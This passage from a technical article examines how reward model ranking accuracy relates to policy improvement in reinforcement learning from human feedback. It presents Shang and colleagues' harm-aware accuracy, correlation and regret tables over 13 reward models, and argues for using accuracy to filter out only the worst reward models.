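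Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward becomes −0.9, and the rates are 0.095 for the best response and −0.05 for the mediocre one. The policy moves straight towards the best response, so this error helps. Reward variance at the start of training doesn't explain the difference, because it is higher with the true reward (0.82) than with the wrong one (0.19).

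Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. But the ratio their proof guarantees between the two times grows slowly, increasing only about threefold when the best response becomes a million times rarer. The result also depends on how the responses are related, because rewarding the mediocre response may help if learning to write it also makes the best one more likely.

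The following table applies their categories to variations on the example. "Common" means an initial probability of 50%. The best response still has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, and the policy loss still assumes exact planning.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Policy loss | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.8 | −1 | 0 | Beneficial: faster progress |
| Common | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | Harmful: the policy gets stuck on it |
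| Common | −1 | 1.2 | 2 | Harmful: the policy settles on it |
| Two bad ones | −0.9 and −1 | −1 and −0.9 | 0 | Benign: training discourages both |
| Almost never written | −1 | 1.2 | 2 | Benign, unless training is very long |

The standard gridworld test gives the same score to the first two errors, because the best response has the highest learned reward in both cases. It gives the last error the worst possible score, although that error might never affect a training run of ordinary length. Solving a small MDP exactly leaves out where the policy starts and how the optimiser changes it, which for language models can determine whether an error matters.

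The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a language model, but Shang and colleagues got similar results with real language models. They asked for responses that met two conditions, such as starting with a verb or containing exactly 13 numbers. A program checked the conditions, so they didn't need a stand-in for the true reward. When one condition was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for meeting either one could leave the model meeting only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both, but in the main example only about half of the runs learned both conditions, and the rest learned neither.

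Reinforcement learning can't reinforce correct responses if the starting model never writes one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models from different stages of pre-training and measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct. Models that did better on this measure before reinforcement learning generally also did better after it.

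### Counting only the errors that matter

Shang and colleagues use their categories to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the reward model scores every dispreferred response below the average score of the language model's own responses to that prompt, since training will usually discourage such responses anyway. Another version gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the language model is likely to write, but this didn't consistently help.

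They trained four language models on each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination, and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They define regret as the percentage of the best achieved improvement that a developer gives up by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. Zero regret means the choice was the best of the 13, not that the policy was optimal or even as good as one trained on the true reward.

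These are the rank correlations between accuracy and improvement in true reward, with the regret in brackets, calculated from their published results:

| Starting model | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.1 (26%) | 0.3 (0%) | −0.2 (28%) |
| Llama 1B | −0.1 (18%) | 0.4 (0%) | −0.4 (24%) |
| OLMo 1B | −0.2 (16%) | −0.2 (22%) | −0.9 (25%) |
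| Qwen 1.7B | 0.3 (3%) | 0.3 (3%) | 0.2 (6%) |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted improvement better for the two Llama models but not for the other two. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts for all four models, and it correlated negatively with improvement for three of them. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and the training prompts, which fits Wen and colleagues' results with paraphrased prompts. Shang and colleagues describe reliable evaluation as an open problem.

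With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. The −0.9 for OLMo is the only correlation in the table that clearly differs from zero. The accuracies on training prompts also ranged only from 78% to 86%, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

The choice of stand-in may matter even more. When Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a reward model from the Skywork family, the correlation for ordinary accuracy with Llama 1B rose from −0.1 to 0.76. Five of the reward models tested were also Skywork models, and they produced the five largest improvements. This suggests that the correlation partly reflects similarity between the stand-in and the reward models being tested. The same may be true of Wen and colleagues' correlations, since all ten of their reward models came from the same language model and the same data.

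### Accuracy as a cheap filter

The best argument for accuracy is that it takes little computation to measure. Malik and colleagues could test a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model in about 8 minutes, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs. Testing 160 reward models took about 30 GPU hours, or 4% of the computation for one PPO run. Accuracy also identifies terrible reward models, such as those trained on flipped labels, and for best-of-n selection it predicts performance well even among decent ones.

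InternLM2, a small reward model, had an accuracy of 83% on Shang and colleagues' training prompts, about average for the 13 reward models. It produced the largest improvement for OLMo but made Llama 1B and Qwen much worse than before training. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained Llama 1B to the original less than 1% of the time. Neither ordinary nor harm-aware accuracy on the training prompts predicted these declines.

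InternLM2's low score on RewardBench 2 was a warning, despite the benchmark's negative correlations with the trained models' performance. InternLM2 was one of only two reward models that scored below 50% on it in Shang and colleagues' test. Rejecting both would have prevented the two disastrous results. They were also the two best reward models for OLMo, but the next best achieved an improvement only about 5% smaller. For each of the other three language models, the best reward model would have been kept.

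Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy is much harder to justify than rejecting those with the lowest. Of the 13 reward models used to train OLMo, the one with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced the smallest improvement. A sensible compromise is to use accuracy to reject the worst reward models, then compare the rest in short training runs with the intended starting model, prompts and optimiser.
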